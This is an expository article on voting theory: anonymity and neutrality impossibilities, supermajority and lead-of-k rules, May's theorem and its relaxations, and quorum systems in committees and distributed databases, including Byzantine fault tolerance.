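The case of two voters and three options shows what "inefficient only" means. One anonymous and neutral rule that always elects a single option picks the voters' first choice if they share one, and otherwise the option that neither put first. If the voters rank a above b above c and b above a above c, this rule elects c, which both put last. Every other such rule must do the same, because exchanging a and b gives the same two ballots, so neither a nor b can win.

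Bubboloni and Gori's proof of the efficient condition generalises the following example. Suppose nine voters rank four options. Three rank them a, b, c, d, three rank them b, c, a, d, and three rank them c, a, b, d. Replacing a with b, b with c and c with a gives the same ballots, so none of these three can win. That leaves only d, which everyone ranks last. The same construction works whenever a prime no larger than m divides n.

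To rule out inefficient winners too, the relabelling has to move every option. With six voters and five options, let a and b alternate in the top two places while c, d and e rotate through the bottom three. Exchanging a and b, and replacing c with d, d with e and e with c, moves every option but gives the same six ballots. This works because 5 = 2 + 3 and both 2 and 3 divide 6.

Conversely, if m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, a rule exists. For any set of ballots, let k be the number of relabellings of the options that leave the set unchanged as a whole, counting the one that changes nothing. Every relabelling except that one changes every complete ranking, so the ballots fall into batches of k, and k divides n. The k relabellings also sort the options into groups whose members can take one another's places. The size of each group divides k and so divides n. Since m is not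 a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, some group contains a single option, which the rule can elect without favouring any label. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) uses a partition of this kind in its proof.

The condition assumes complete rankings and is harder to meet when ballots are incomplete. Suppose each of seven voters names just one of five options, so that two options get two votes each and three get one vote each. Swapping the first two and rotating the other three moves every option but leaves the totals unchanged, so no anonymous and neutral rule can elect a single winner. If the seven voters ranked all five options, an anonymous and neutral rule could always elect a single winner. Xia shows that the impossibility applies to New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, in which voters could rank up to five candidates.

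When no such rule exists, the group can break ties by an order fixed in advance, which keeps anonymity but not neutrality, or by one appointed voter's ranking, which keeps neutrality but not anonymity. According to *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), most common rules, including plurality voting, use a fixed order, so they can be neutral only for special numbers of voters and options. Bubboloni and Gori show that if one member, such as a president, may count differently while the others remain interchangeable, a neutral and efficient rule that always elects one winner exists for any number of voters and options. Xia constructs tie-breaking rules that violate anonymity or neutrality only on sets of ballots where any rule would.

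### Protecting the status quo

A supermajority rule favours one answer even when there is no tie, whereas a tie-breaking rule does so only in a tie. In the US Senate, where closing a debate takes 60 votes, 41 senators can keep it open. Critics object that such rules let a minority decide, although the 41 can only prevent a change, not make one. The objection therefore depends on whether leaving things as they are is as much a decision as changing them, which it plainly is for people harmed by the status quo.

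Nakada and colleagues measure what voters lose under a supermajority rule by the chance that the result agrees with a voter's own vote. With nine voters, a two-thirds rule and simple majority differ only when exactly five support a proposal, and the two-thirds rule then satisfies four voters instead of five. If the vote always splits this way and each voter is equally likely to be among the five, everyone gets their way only four times in nine under the two-thirds rule, and all of them would be better off if its decisions were reversed. Nakada and colleagues call a rule *robust* if, whatever the probabilities of the different combinations of votes, at least one voter gets their way more than half the time. Simple majority is the only robust anonymous rule for an odd number of voters, and no anonymous rule is robust for an even number.

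This comparison gives the same weight to an unwanted change as to a missed one. If an unwanted change instead harms each opponent c times as much as a wanted change benefits each supporter, a proposal with five supporters and four opponents does more good than harm only if 5 is greater than 4c, and one with six supporters and three opponents only if 6 is greater than 3c. A quota of six is therefore best when c is between 1.25 and 2, and anyone who defends a two-thirds rule for nine voters in these terms has to argue that c is in that range.

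Favouring one answer is easy to justify for some questions, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and some changes are hard to undo. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that a breach of neutrality shows only that favouring one side needs a justification, and offers one for spending bills. Special interests tend to favour such bills, so a three-fifths requirement offsets their influence. But this holds only where the bias is towards spending, and special interests can use the same requirement to defend money they already receive.

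Protecting minorities is a weaker justification. In 2008, 52.3% of California's voters approved a constitutional amendment that ended same-sex couples' right to marry. A two-thirds requirement would have stopped it, but the same requirement introduced a year later would have protected the ban. According to a Star Tribune column on the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg's work, supermajority rules do not distinguish between kinds of minority, so they can strengthen powerful ones as easily as vulnerable ones.

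Prior consent does not settle the matter either. Nakada and colleagues describe a group split over an amendment, where each side believes that more than two thirds of the group shares its view. Everyone then supports a two-thirds rule, but only because at least one side overestimates its support.

A supermajority rule protects the default, which may not be the arrangement there is good reason to protect. If three members of a five-member committee adopted its statutes by simple majority and the quota later rose to four, the same three could not now repeal them. Conversely, if a law expires after five years and renewing it takes four of the five votes, any two members can end it by withholding their votes.

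## Positive quotas, monotonicity and May's theorem

A rule that protects the status quo is not neutral, but it can still ensure that extra support never hurts a proposal. For example, if a proposal needs four votes to pass, gaining a supporter cannot make it fail. Social choice theorists state this requirement in several ways, three of which have similar names but different effects.

### Three conditions on support

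The three conditions are a positive quota (nothing passes without support), monotonicity (more support for the winning option never overturns the result) and positive responsiveness (one voter's move towards an option breaks a tie in its favour). A voter moves towards yes by switching from no to abstention, from abstention to yes, or from no to yes. To apply positive responsiveness to the committee of five, suppose members may abstain and the result can be yes, no or a tie.

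Any rule that never ties meets the condition on ties. This includes the odd-number rule, under which a second supporter can defeat a proposal. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, excludes the odd-number rule by building monotonicity into the condition. If yes is winning or tied and one voter moves towards yes, then yes must win. Hoots (2015), in *Strong quota pair systems and May's theorem on median semilattices*, proves that this is equivalent to monotonicity plus the requirement that changing any single vote ends a tie. From here on, positive responsiveness has May's meaning.

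| Rule for the committee of five | Nothing passes without support | Monotonic | Positively responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposal passes (quota 0) | no | yes | yes |
| An odd number of supporters passes a proposal | yes | no | no |
| Four votes win for either answer, otherwise a tie | yes | yes | no |
| Four votes pass a proposal, otherwise it fails | yes | yes | yes |

Positive responsiveness is therefore stronger than monotonicity. The rule that needs four votes for either answer is monotonic but not positively responsive, because a committee tied at 2–3 is still tied at 3–2 after one opponent switches to yes. Any quota rule under which a proposal either passes or fails is positively responsive, because it never produces a tie and an additional yes vote never makes a passing proposal fail. This is true even of quota 0, under which a proposal needs no support to pass.

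### The theorem and its proof

May considered rules for n voters and two options. Each voter supports one option or abstains, and the rule must select either an option or a tie for every profile. May proved that such a rule is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive if and only if the option with more votes wins and equal votes give a tie.

This rule requires a majority of *votes cast*, which differs from a quota of more than half the voters. If two committee members vote yes, one votes no and two abstain, the proposal passes two to one, but it would fail under a quota of 3. The two rules agree when an odd number of voters all vote.

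A majority of votes cast clearly meets the three conditions. To prove the converse, take any rule that meets them.

1. *Only the counts matter.* By anonymity, the result depends only on how many voters say yes, how many say no and how many abstain.
2. *Equal counts tie.* Suppose two members vote yes, two vote no and one abstains, and yes wins. If everyone reverses their vote, neutrality makes no the winner. But the counts are still two, two and one, so yes must still win, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that no cannot win, so the result is a tie.
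3. *A lead of one vote wins.* Suppose yes leads by 3–2. If one yes voter abstained instead, the votes would be equal and the result a tie. When that voter moves back from abstention to yes, positive responsiveness makes yes win.
4. *Every larger lead wins.* Suppose yes leads by two. If one yes voter abstained, the lead would be one, and yes would win. When that voter returns to yes, the win stands. The same reasoning takes a lead of two to a lead of three, and so on.
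5. *The same is true of no.* By neutrality, no wins whenever it leads.

If nobody may abstain, five members never split evenly, so the proof needs a different start. Suppose yes does not win with three votes to two. By neutrality, no does not win with three votes to two either, so yes wins or ties when it has two votes against three. If one opponent then switches to yes, positive responsiveness makes yes win with three votes to two, which contradicts the assumption.

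The theorem covers only two options. May thought this was enough, because a group could build its choice among many options from its choices between pairs. Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive, meaning that a group that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Majority preferences can violate this by running in a cycle. Arrow added that with three or more options, many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up points based on each voter's ranking.

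### Dropping one condition at a time

None of the conditions follows from the others, since for each one Hansen gives a rule that violates only that condition. If the rule need not give a single result, the group can adopt both options when the votes are equal.

Without anonymity, votes can have different weights. If A's vote counts twice, A and B beat C and D, and A ties against B and C. A weighted rule is neutral and positively responsive as long as every weight is positive. A member with no weight could never break a tie, so the rule would not be positively responsive. The county rule described by Bartholdi and colleagues is not a weighted rule, but it also has both properties when nobody abstains, because it never ties.

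Without neutrality, a rule can set different standards for the two answers. In Hansen's example, a proposal passes if it has more than twice as many votes for as against, ties if it has exactly twice as many, and fails otherwise. In the committee, it would pass at 3–1, tie at 2–1 and fail at 3–2. This rule violates only neutrality. Deciding by majority of votes cast but counting an even split as a rejection also violates only neutrality, as does requiring four votes to pass a proposal and otherwise keeping the status quo.

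If positive responsiveness is not required, a supermajority rule can be neutral by setting the same quota for both answers and declaring a tie if neither reaches it. Goodin and List show that such a rule meets a weaker condition, under which a tie is broken if enough voters change their votes in the same direction. If the committee needs four votes for either answer, two opponents must switch to turn a tie at 2–3 into a yes. In a body of 100 that needed 60 votes for either answer, turning a tie at 41–59 into a yes would take 19 switches.

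Supermajority rules therefore violate one condition or the other, depending on what happens when nobody reaches the quota. Goodin and List describe this as a trilemma. A minority veto, neutrality, and no ties when one side has more votes are three properties of which a group can have only two. Suppose two members of five can stop a yes at 3–2. By neutrality, two members can also stop a no at 2–3. The result at 3–2 is then either a win for the smaller side, which no neutral and monotonic rule allows, or a tie.

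### Requiring a lead

A group that wants more than a bare majority can require a margin instead of a number of votes. Under a *lead-of-k* rule, an option wins if it is at least k votes ahead, and otherwise the result is a tie. With n voters, a lead of one gives the majority of votes cast, and a lead of n gives unanimity. García Lapresta and Llamazares Rodríguez characterized these rules in *Majority decisions based on difference of votes*. Earlier writers had mentioned the rules but not analysed them.

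The committee's rules differ most when members abstain. The table gives the number of votes an option needs to win.

| Rule | 5 votes cast | 4 cast | 3 cast | 2 cast | 1 cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lead of 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | cannot win |
| Lead of 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | cannot win | cannot win |
| Three votes for either answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | cannot win | cannot win |
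| Four votes for either answer | 4 | 4 | cannot win | cannot win | cannot win |

Llamazares (2005), in *The forgotten decision rules*, argues for requiring a minimum lead, using an example with 101 voters. Under a majority of votes cast, an option can win 1–0 while 100 people abstain. A quota of 51 prevents that, but it lets an option win at 51–50 and not at 50–0, which is odd if the quota is meant to ensure wide support. If the rule requires a lead of 26 votes, an option wins at 26–0 or 27–1, and needs 64 votes if everyone takes part.

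A required lead also makes results more stable. After one option wins under a lead-of-k rule, at least k voters must change their votes for the other option to win, and k are sometimes enough. (Llamazares numbers the rules from zero, so the lead-of-k rule has index k − 1.) Llamazares proves that, among anonymous, neutral and monotonic rules with exactly this much stability, the lead-of-k rule leaves the fewest ties, since it elects an option whenever another such rule does.

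Only the lead matters under lead-of-k rules, so replacing one yes and one no with two abstentions never changes the result. Llamazares proves that, with at least three voters, these are the only rules that have this property, called cancellation, and are also anonymous, neutral, monotonic and weakly Paretian. After all such pairs cancel, at most one side has votes left, and the number left is the lead. Monotonicity then implies that there is a smallest lead that wins.

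### How abstention separates leads from fixed quotas

Houy (2007), in *A new characterization of absolute qualified majority voting*, shows that a single condition distinguishes lead-of-k rules from neutral rules with a fixed quota above half the voters. Suppose A, B and C vote yes, D votes no and E abstains. With a quota of 4 for either answer, the result is a tie. E can make yes win by voting for it, but D cannot do so by abstaining, which leaves yes with three votes. Under a lead-of-3 rule the result is also a tie, but either change makes yes win, because 4–1 and 3–0 are both leads of three.

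Houy's theorems express this contrast as conditions on every profile in which someone abstains and someone votes no. Both families are anonymous, neutral, monotonic and weakly Paretian. For the lead-of-k rules, the extra condition is that an abstainer can improve the result for yes by voting yes if and only if an opponent can improve it by abstaining. Houy interprets this condition as giving abstainers and opponents equal power. For fixed quotas, the extra condition is that these two improvements are never both possible in the same profile. Unanimity is the only rule in both families.

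The neutral supermajorities in these theorems can end in a tie, whereas most legislatures keep the status quo when a proposal falls short. *A Note on Qualified Majority Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) covers this case by weakening neutrality. Under *q-neutrality*, reversing every vote changes the winner exactly when one of the options has at least q votes. In a five-member committee that needs four votes to pass a proposal, reversing a 4–1 vote turns a pass into a failure, but a proposal with a 3–2 vote fails either way. For each q above half the voters, Hermida-Rivera proves that a rule that always picks one of the two options is anonymous, monotonic and q-neutral if and only if one particular option wins when it gets at least q votes and the other wins otherwise.

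For q at or below half, no rule meets the conditions. Suppose q is 2 and, of five members, two vote yes, two vote no and one abstains. Both sides have two votes, so the conditions require that reversing every vote change the winner. But the reversal leaves the counts unchanged, so under anonymity the winner must stay the same. The conditions therefore exclude rules like the US Supreme Court's, under which four of the nine justices can decide to hear a case. The theorem identifies what each supermajority gives up, but it offers little help in choosing one, because q is already part of the condition.

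### Quotas that vary with the number of abstentions

Anonymity and monotonicity alone allow many more rules, and Perry and Powers (2010), in *Anonymity, monotonicity, and quota pair systems*, describe all of them. A *quota pair system* sets two quotas, one for yes and one for no, for each possible number of abstentions. With n voters and a abstentions, the quotas must meet three conditions:

- Each quota is between 0 and n + 1 − a. At the upper limit it is one more than the number of votes cast, so that answer cannot win.
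- The two quotas add up to at least n + 1 − a, so that yes and no cannot both win.
- With one more abstention, each quota stays the same or falls by one.

The last condition expresses monotonicity. Suppose three yes votes are enough when one committee member abstains. If that member then votes yes, four must be enough, so the quota at full turnout can be at most one higher. If an opponent also abstains instead, three must still be enough, so the quota cannot rise when turnout falls. Perry and Powers prove that a rule for two options is anonymous and monotonic if and only if some quota pair system produces it.

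Neutrality requires the two quotas to be equal. In *Anonymous and positively responsive aggregation rules*, Hoots and Powers (2015) drop neutrality but keep positive responsiveness. With n voters and a abstentions, the quotas must then add up to n + 1 − a or n + 2 − a. If they add up to n + 1 − a, no vote with a abstentions ends in a tie. If they add up to n + 2 − a, a tie occurs only when each answer is one vote short of its quota. A vote from an abstainer must break that tie, so in this case neither quota may be higher with a − 1 abstentions than with a. For a majority of votes cast among five voters, both quotas are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 as abstentions rise from zero to five.

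Hoots lists the number of rules for small groups, which shows how much each condition excludes.

| Conditions | 2 voters | 3 voters | 4 voters | 5 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous and monotonic | 35 | 126 | 462 | 1,716 |
| Also positively responsive | 17 | 41 | 99 | 239 |
| Also neutral, but not necessarily positively responsive | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Neutral and positively responsive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

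The 20 neutral rules for five voters include the five lead-of-k rules, the rules with a fixed quota of 3 or 4 votes for either answer, and the rule that always declares a tie. Of the 239 positively responsive rules, 99 pass a proposal even if all five members abstain, so a positively responsive rule often has no positive quota.

### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

Anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity are easy to accept, but positive responsiveness is much more demanding. If a million voters split evenly and one opponent had stayed at home instead, positive responsiveness would require the proposal to pass, although a recount would probably shift more than one vote. Someone who thinks that a group this divided has no clear view will want to treat near-ties as ties, which the condition forbids. If equal votes produce a tie, the condition amounts to saying that a lead of one vote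 wins, which is nearly the whole theorem. Goodin and List agree that the condition "does a lot of work". A formula that Hoots credits to Young, Taylor and Zwicker gives about 2 × 10²⁹ anonymous, neutral and monotonic rules for 100 voters, of which only one is positively responsive.

One reply is that positive responsiveness does not determine which votes should tie. Quota rules with a default satisfy it, and so does a rule that passes everything. It implies majority rule only when combined with neutrality and anonymity. This is true, but it does not resolve the problem of near-ties, since people who object to positive responsiveness usually accept neutrality and anonymity.

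A better reply is that most of the theorem holds without positive responsiveness. Under any anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule, an option can win only if it has more votes than the other. Suppose "yes" won with 40 votes to 45. If everyone reversed their vote, "no" would win by neutrality, with 40 votes to 45. But "yes" would then have more votes than when it won, and "no" would have fewer, so by anonymity and monotonicity "yes" would win, which is a contradiction. All of the 2 × 10²⁹ rules therefore agree with the majority whenever they choose a winner, and differ only in how often they declare a tie. Llamazares concludes that the majority of votes cast is the most decisive of them. Someone who wants as few ties as possible can therefore reach May's result without assuming positive responsiveness. Goodin and List similarly replace it with the condition that a tie is allowed only when the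 votes are equal. These versions show more clearly that the question is whether a narrow lead should count as a decision.

Other substitutes again let a single voter decide for everyone. Llamazares also uses neutrality, cancellation and the requirement that an option wins if it has some supporters and no opponents to derive majority rule among votes cast. After the opposing votes cancel, any side with a vote left wins. But if 100 of 101 people abstain, that requirement lets the remaining voter decide, a result Llamazares criticises elsewhere in the same paper.

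Duggan (2017), in *May's theorem in one dimension*, calls positive responsiveness "restrictive" and replaces it with the requirement that the group's "at least as good as" relation be transitive across several options. The options lie along a line, like low, medium and high budgets, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duggan proves that, when no voter is indifferent between any two options, a rule meets this requirement and is anonymous, neutral and Paretian if and only if the number of voters is odd and the rule is majority rule.

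A supermajority rule fails this test. Suppose the five-member committee needs four votes to choose either option in a pair. Two members rank the budgets low, medium, high, two rank them medium, high, low, and one ranks them high, medium, low. Low gets two votes to three against both medium and high, so both pairs are ties, but medium beats high by four to one. The group finds high as good as low and low as good as medium, yet it prefers medium to high. Duggan's argument is convincing for budgets and tax rates, where options have a natural order, but it does not apply to a single yes-or-no question.

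Llamazares proves that under any rule that elects an option in some profiles but not all, one voter can end that option's win in at least one profile. Requiring a lead moves the point at which this happens and softens the effect. If the required lead is 26, one voter can turn a win into a tie but cannot hand victory to the other side. But if a tie leaves the law unchanged, a reform's supporters lose just as much when their lead falls from 26 to 25 as they would under majority rule when it falls from one to zero.

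## Quorum systems: winning coalitions that always share a member

A low quota can let two separate groups win at once. Suppose the committee of five has a quota of 2. A and B vote to sell the office building, C and D vote to lease it to a school, and both proposals pass. With a quota of 3, both could pass only if some member voted for both.

In a quorum system, any two winning coalitions share a member. This prevents contradictory decisions as long as no member supports two contradictory proposals. A committee may still reach no decision, for example when its members are split between selling, leasing and doing nothing.

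### How much overlap a quota guarantees

Two coalitions of q voters with no member in common need 2q voters, so a quota of q among n voters gives a quorum system exactly when q is greater than n/2. Any two winning coalitions then share at least 2q − n voters.

Sometimes any two of three proposals are compatible, but all three together are not. Suppose nine voters can afford two of three projects. Voters 1 to 3 support the first and second projects, voters 4 to 6 the first and third, and voters 7 to 9 the second and third. Each project has six votes, so a quota of 6 passes all three, although no voter supports more than two. To prevent this, the voting rule must ensure that any three winning coalitions share a voter.

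In general, any r winning coalitions share a voter exactly when r(n − q) is smaller than n. The proof has two halves.

1. A winning coalition leaves out at most n − q voters, so r of them together leave out at most r(n − q). If that is less than n, at least one voter belongs to all of them.
2. If r(n − q) is at least n, divide the voters into r groups of at most n − q. For each group, the voters outside it number at least q, so they win. Every voter is missing from one of these r coalitions, so nobody belongs to all of them.

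The table applies the formula to nine voters.

| Quota | Voters a winning coalition can leave out | Smallest overlap of two winning coalitions | Winning coalitions certain to share a voter | Winning coalitions, out of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 382 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 256 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 130 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 46 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | any number | 1 |

Three winning coalitions always share a voter only if the quota is more than two thirds of the voters. For r coalitions, the quota must be more than (r − 1)/r of the voters. Such quotas make proposals much harder to pass. If nine voters each decide by a fair coin toss, a proposal passes half the time with a quota of 5 but only 9% of the time with a quota of 7. If the quota is a fixed fraction of the voters above one half, the chance of passing shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

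Giving up anonymity does not avoid this problem if all seats remain equal. *Intersection Problems in Extremal Combinatorics* (2021) describes Péter Frankl's 1981 conjecture that if any three winning coalitions share a voter, and rearrangements that keep the same coalitions winning can move any voter to any seat, then the fraction of coalitions that win must fall to zero as the number of voters grows. David Ellis and Bhargav Narayanan have since proved it. By contrast, the paper notes that simple majority among an odd number of voters lets half of all coalitions win, the most that any quorum system allows.

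Giving members unequal power makes it easy to ensure that winning coalitions overlap. If the chair has a veto, every winning coalition includes the chair. Savaglio and Vannucci describe rules that require the consent of every member of one particular bare majority, which may differ from question to question. If A, B and C must all approve spending, while C, D and E must all approve changes to the statutes, the winning coalitions on each question form a quorum system. Neither system is anonymous, and the two questions have different sets of winning coalitions.

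### Quorum systems that cannot grow

With a quota of 4, the committee of five has a quorum system of six winning coalitions. Simple majority adds the ten coalitions of three, and any two winning coalitions still share a member. No more coalitions can be added, because a coalition of two would share no member with the other three, who already win.

The quorum systems to which no coalition can be added are exactly the yes-no neutral families. The proof considers each coalition together with the voters outside it.

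1. In a quorum system, a coalition and its outsiders never both win, because they share nobody.
2. In a yes-no neutral family, exactly one of the two wins. Any two winning coalitions must therefore overlap. If S and T won without sharing a voter, the outsiders of S would include all of T, so they would also win by closure, which neutrality forbids. And the family cannot grow, because the outsiders of any losing coalition already win.
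3. Conversely, suppose that in some quorum system neither S nor its outsiders win. Choose S to be whichever of the two has members, and add it to the family together with every larger coalition that contains it. Any coalition that already won must share a voter with S, since otherwise it would lie entirely among the outsiders, who would then win by closure. The larger family is still a quorum system, so the original one could grow.

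*Notes on CSPs and Polymorphisms* (2022) states the same result for "intersecting families", which is what mathematicians call quorum systems. It adds that a quorum system is yes-no neutral exactly when half of all coalitions win, because neutrality means that for every coalition, either it or the group of everyone outside it wins, but not both. *Experimental algorithms for the dualization problem* (2025) uses this count as its test for neutrality.

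In a five-member committee, majority with a chair's veto has 11 winning coalitions out of 32, and up to five more can be added with every two still sharing a member. Adding the coalitions of three or four members without the chair gives simple majority. Adding the chair alone and the chair with any one colleague makes the chair a dictator. A compromise lets the chair win with any one colleague and the other four win together. All three extensions are yes-no neutral, although they distribute power very differently.

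Only a dictatorship has both yes-no neutrality and three-way overlap. Suppose a family of winning coalitions has both properties, and S and T win. If the voters common to S and T lost, everyone else would win by neutrality, and S, T and this third coalition would have no member in common. So the common voters must win. Repeating the argument shows that the voters who belong to every winning coalition also form a winning coalition. If there were two or more of them, any one alone would lose, and so would everyone else together, because each side would lack a voter who belongs to every winning coalition. Neutrality doesn't allow both sides to lose, so there is exactly one such voter, who is a dictator.

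### Seven voters on seven lines

The Fano plane is a geometry of seven points and seven lines, in which each line has three points and any two lines share exactly one point. Let the points be voters and the lines be {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7} and {3, 5, 6}. A coalition wins if it contains a line, so any two winning coalitions share a voter.

Of the 35 coalitions of three, only the seven lines win. Adding one of the other four voters to a line gives 28 winning coalitions of four. These are all different because two lines together have five points, so no coalition of four contains both. The seven losing coalitions of four each consist of the voters outside one line. All 29 coalitions of five or more win. The total is 64 of 128 coalitions, so the family is yes-no neutral, and no coalition can be added without creating two winning coalitions that share no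 member.

If the voters sit round a table in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 7, 5 and everyone moves one place along, the line {1, 2, 3} becomes {2, 4, 6}. The next move gives {3, 4, 7}, and so on through all seven lines. Repeating the move takes any voter to any other seat without changing a result, so the rule is equitable: it gives all seven voters equal roles. Its winning coalitions of three are also as small as the square-root bound allows for seven voters.

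However, the rule is not anonymous. If voters 1, 2 and 3 support a proposal and the other four oppose it, it passes. If voters 3 and 4 then swap votes, the proposal fails, because supporters 1, 2 and 4 do not form a line, while opponents 3, 5 and 6 do.

The rule disagrees with simple majority in 14 of the 128 profiles, all of them four-to-three splits. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, each voter has a 28% chance of deciding the result, compared with 31% under simple majority.

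As with the earlier rule of two winning pairs, no weights and threshold can reproduce this one. Each voter is on three of the seven winning lines, so adding up the lines' weights gives three times the total weight, which must be at least seven times the threshold. Each voter is also in four of the seven losing coalitions of four, so four times the total weight must be less than seven times the threshold, which is a contradiction.

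### Computers that must agree

Computer scientists developed quorum systems to keep copies of data consistent when some machines fail. Vukolić's *The Origin of Quorum Systems* traces the idea to legislatures, where requiring a majority prevents inconsistent decisions.

Robert Thomas proposed a solution in a 1976 technical report, *A Solution to the Update Problem for Multiple Copy Data Bases*, and in a 1979 article, *A Majority Consensus Approach to Concurrency Control for Multiple Copy Databases*. Suppose several sites hold copies of three numbers, x, y and z, which all equal 1 and must always add up to 3. One request sets x to −1 and y to 3. Another sets y to −1 and z to 3. Either request alone keeps the total at 3, but applying both makes it 1 or 5, depending on the order.

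In Thomas's method, the sites vote on each request, and a majority must approve it. No site approves two conflicting requests that are pending at the same time, and any two majorities share a site, so the system cannot accept both requests. Thomas remarks in a footnote that the approving groups need not be majorities, because "the only requirement" is that any two overlap. Including a very reliable site in most of the groups might help, for example.

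Overlap prevents conflicting decisions, but it can also leave a system unable to decide. If four sites split evenly between two conflicting requests, neither gets the three votes needed for a majority. Thomas therefore lets a site vote to "pass" when a request conflicts with one it has already approved, and the system rejects any request that can no longer win a majority.

In *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data*, Gifford (1979) gave copies of a file different numbers of votes and set separate quotas for reading and writing. The two quotas must add up to more than the total number of votes, so any group of copies with enough votes for a read includes at least one that the latest write updated. The same condition stops yes and no from both winning under the quota pairs in the previous section.

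In one of Gifford's examples, three servers have two, one and one votes. A read takes two votes and a write takes three. The first server can answer a read alone, but a write needs that server and one of the others. If each server is unavailable 1% of the time, reads fail about 0.02% of the time and writes about 1%.

According to Naor and Wool's *The Load, Capacity, and Availability of Quorum Systems* (1998), Hector Garcia-Molina and Daniel Barbara (1985) were the first to study these protocols explicitly as families of overlapping sets. They called a quorum system listed by its minimal winning coalitions a *coterie*. Coterie A *dominates* a different coterie B if every coalition in B contains a coalition in A. The non-dominated coteries therefore correspond to the quorum systems that cannot gain a winning coalition without losing the overlap, and *Counting self-dual monotone Boolean functions*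 (2023) reports that the two are equal in number.

### Permission from a few machines

Sometimes only one machine at a time may use a shared resource. Asking every other machine for permission takes 2(N − 1) messages in a network of N machines. Maekawa's *A √N Algorithm for Mutual Exclusion in Decentralized Systems* (1985) instead assigns each machine a small group to ask. Any two groups share a machine, and that machine gives permission to only one request at a time.

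To divide the work evenly, Maekawa required every group to have K machines and every machine to belong to K groups. Each member of a group then belongs to K − 1 other groups. Every other group must share a member with this one, so there are at most K(K − 1) others, and the network has at most N = K(K − 1) + 1 machines. Groups that reach this limit form a finite projective plane. Such planes exist whenever K − 1 is a power of a prime, and the Fano plane is the case K = 3.

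With 21 machines, K is 5. A machine belongs to its own group, so it sends four requests, receives four permissions and sends four releases, a total of 12 messages instead of 40. If several machines send requests at once, each may hold some permissions that the others need. Machines with later requests must then give up the permissions they hold, which raises the total to as much as about 5√N messages.

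### Small coalitions against reliable ones

Naor and Wool define the *load* of a quorum system as the fraction of requests that its busiest member must handle when the work is spread as well as possible. If the seven Fano lines take turns as the quorum, each machine handles three requests in seven, compared with four in seven under simple majority.

Let c be the size of the smallest winning coalition. Every request involves at least c of the n machines, so the load is at least c/n. Every winning coalition shares a member with the smallest one, so some member of the smallest one handles at least 1/c of all requests. The larger of c/n and 1/c is always at least 1/√n, so no quorum system has a load below 1/√n.

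Weighted voting cannot get near this limit. Each winning coalition has more than half of the total weight, so a voter picked at random in proportion to weight takes part in more than half of all requests. At least one voter therefore has a load above one half, whatever the weights.

The table compares simple majority with projective planes and gives the number of machines that can fail, in any combination, without stopping the system from acting.

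| Machines | Smallest majority | Size of a line | Load, majority | Load, lines | Failures always survived, majority | Failures always survived, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 57% | 43% | 3 | 2 |
| 21 | 11 | 5 | 52% | 24% | 10 | 4 |
| 993 | 497 | 32 | 50% | 3% | 496 | 31 |
| 10,303 | 5,152 | 102 | 50% | 1% | 5,151 | 101 |

Vukolić notes that no quorum system can always survive more failures than simple majority. If every member of the smallest winning coalition fails, every other winning coalition loses a member, so a few failures can disable a system with small coalitions.

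Suppose each machine fails independently 10% of the time. With seven machines, simple majority cannot act 0.27% of the time and the Fano family 0.68%. With 10,303 machines, all 102 machines on a given line work only about once in 46,000 times, so the chance that at least one of the 10,303 lines is fully working is at most 22%. Simple majority almost never fails at that size. Naor and Wool report that simple majority is the most reliable quorum system when each machine works more than half the time, and that a single machine is best when each usually fails.

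Their own designs combine small coalitions with reliability. One arranges the machines in a grid, where a winning coalition joins a path from left to right with a path from top to bottom. Any two winning coalitions share a machine because the left-right path of one must cross the top-bottom path of the other. Unlike a line in a projective plane, a path can go round failed machines. With about 10,000 machines, the load is between 1.4% and 2.8%. The system's chance of failure falls exponentially with √n if each machine works more than half the time.

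Separating reads from writes also lowers the load. *Read-Write Quorum Systems Made Practical* (2021) describes six machines in two rows of three, where a read uses a row and a write uses a column. Every row shares a machine with every column, though the two rows share none. With equal numbers of reads and writes, the load is 5/12, or 42%, compared with 67% for a simple majority of six.

Small winning coalitions are useful in computer networks because they save messages and leave the other machines free for other work. They save little in a large election, where everybody can vote anyway.

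### Members that lie

An overlap of one machine is enough only if that machine follows the protocol. The scheme fails if the shared machine approves two conflicting requests or returns old data after receiving the latest update. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, were the first to study quorum systems whose members may behave arbitrarily.

Suppose up to t of n machines may lie or stay silent. The honest machines must be able to win alone, so the quota can be at most n − t. Any two winning coalitions must also share an honest machine, which means that the two coalitions and the coalition of honest machines must have a member in common. By the overlap formula with r = 3, a quota of n − t guarantees this exactly when 3t < n.

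The smallest network therefore has 3t + 1 machines and a quota of 2t + 1, just over two thirds. With four machines and one liar, the quota is 3, and any two winning coalitions share at least two machines, at least one of which is honest. Three machines are not enough, because the quota could be at most 2 and the liar might be the only machine that two coalitions share.

If digital signatures protect the data, one honest machine in the overlap is enough, because a liar can withhold a record or return an old one but cannot forge a new one. Without signatures, the simplest method is to require the honest machines in the overlap to outnumber the liars. Any two winning coalitions must then share at least 2t + 1 machines, so with a quota of n − t, n must be greater than 4t. For one liar, the smallest such system has five machines and a quota of 4. Vukolić points out that more complicated protocols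 can store unsigned data safely with the two-thirds quorums.

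## Turnout quorums and abstention

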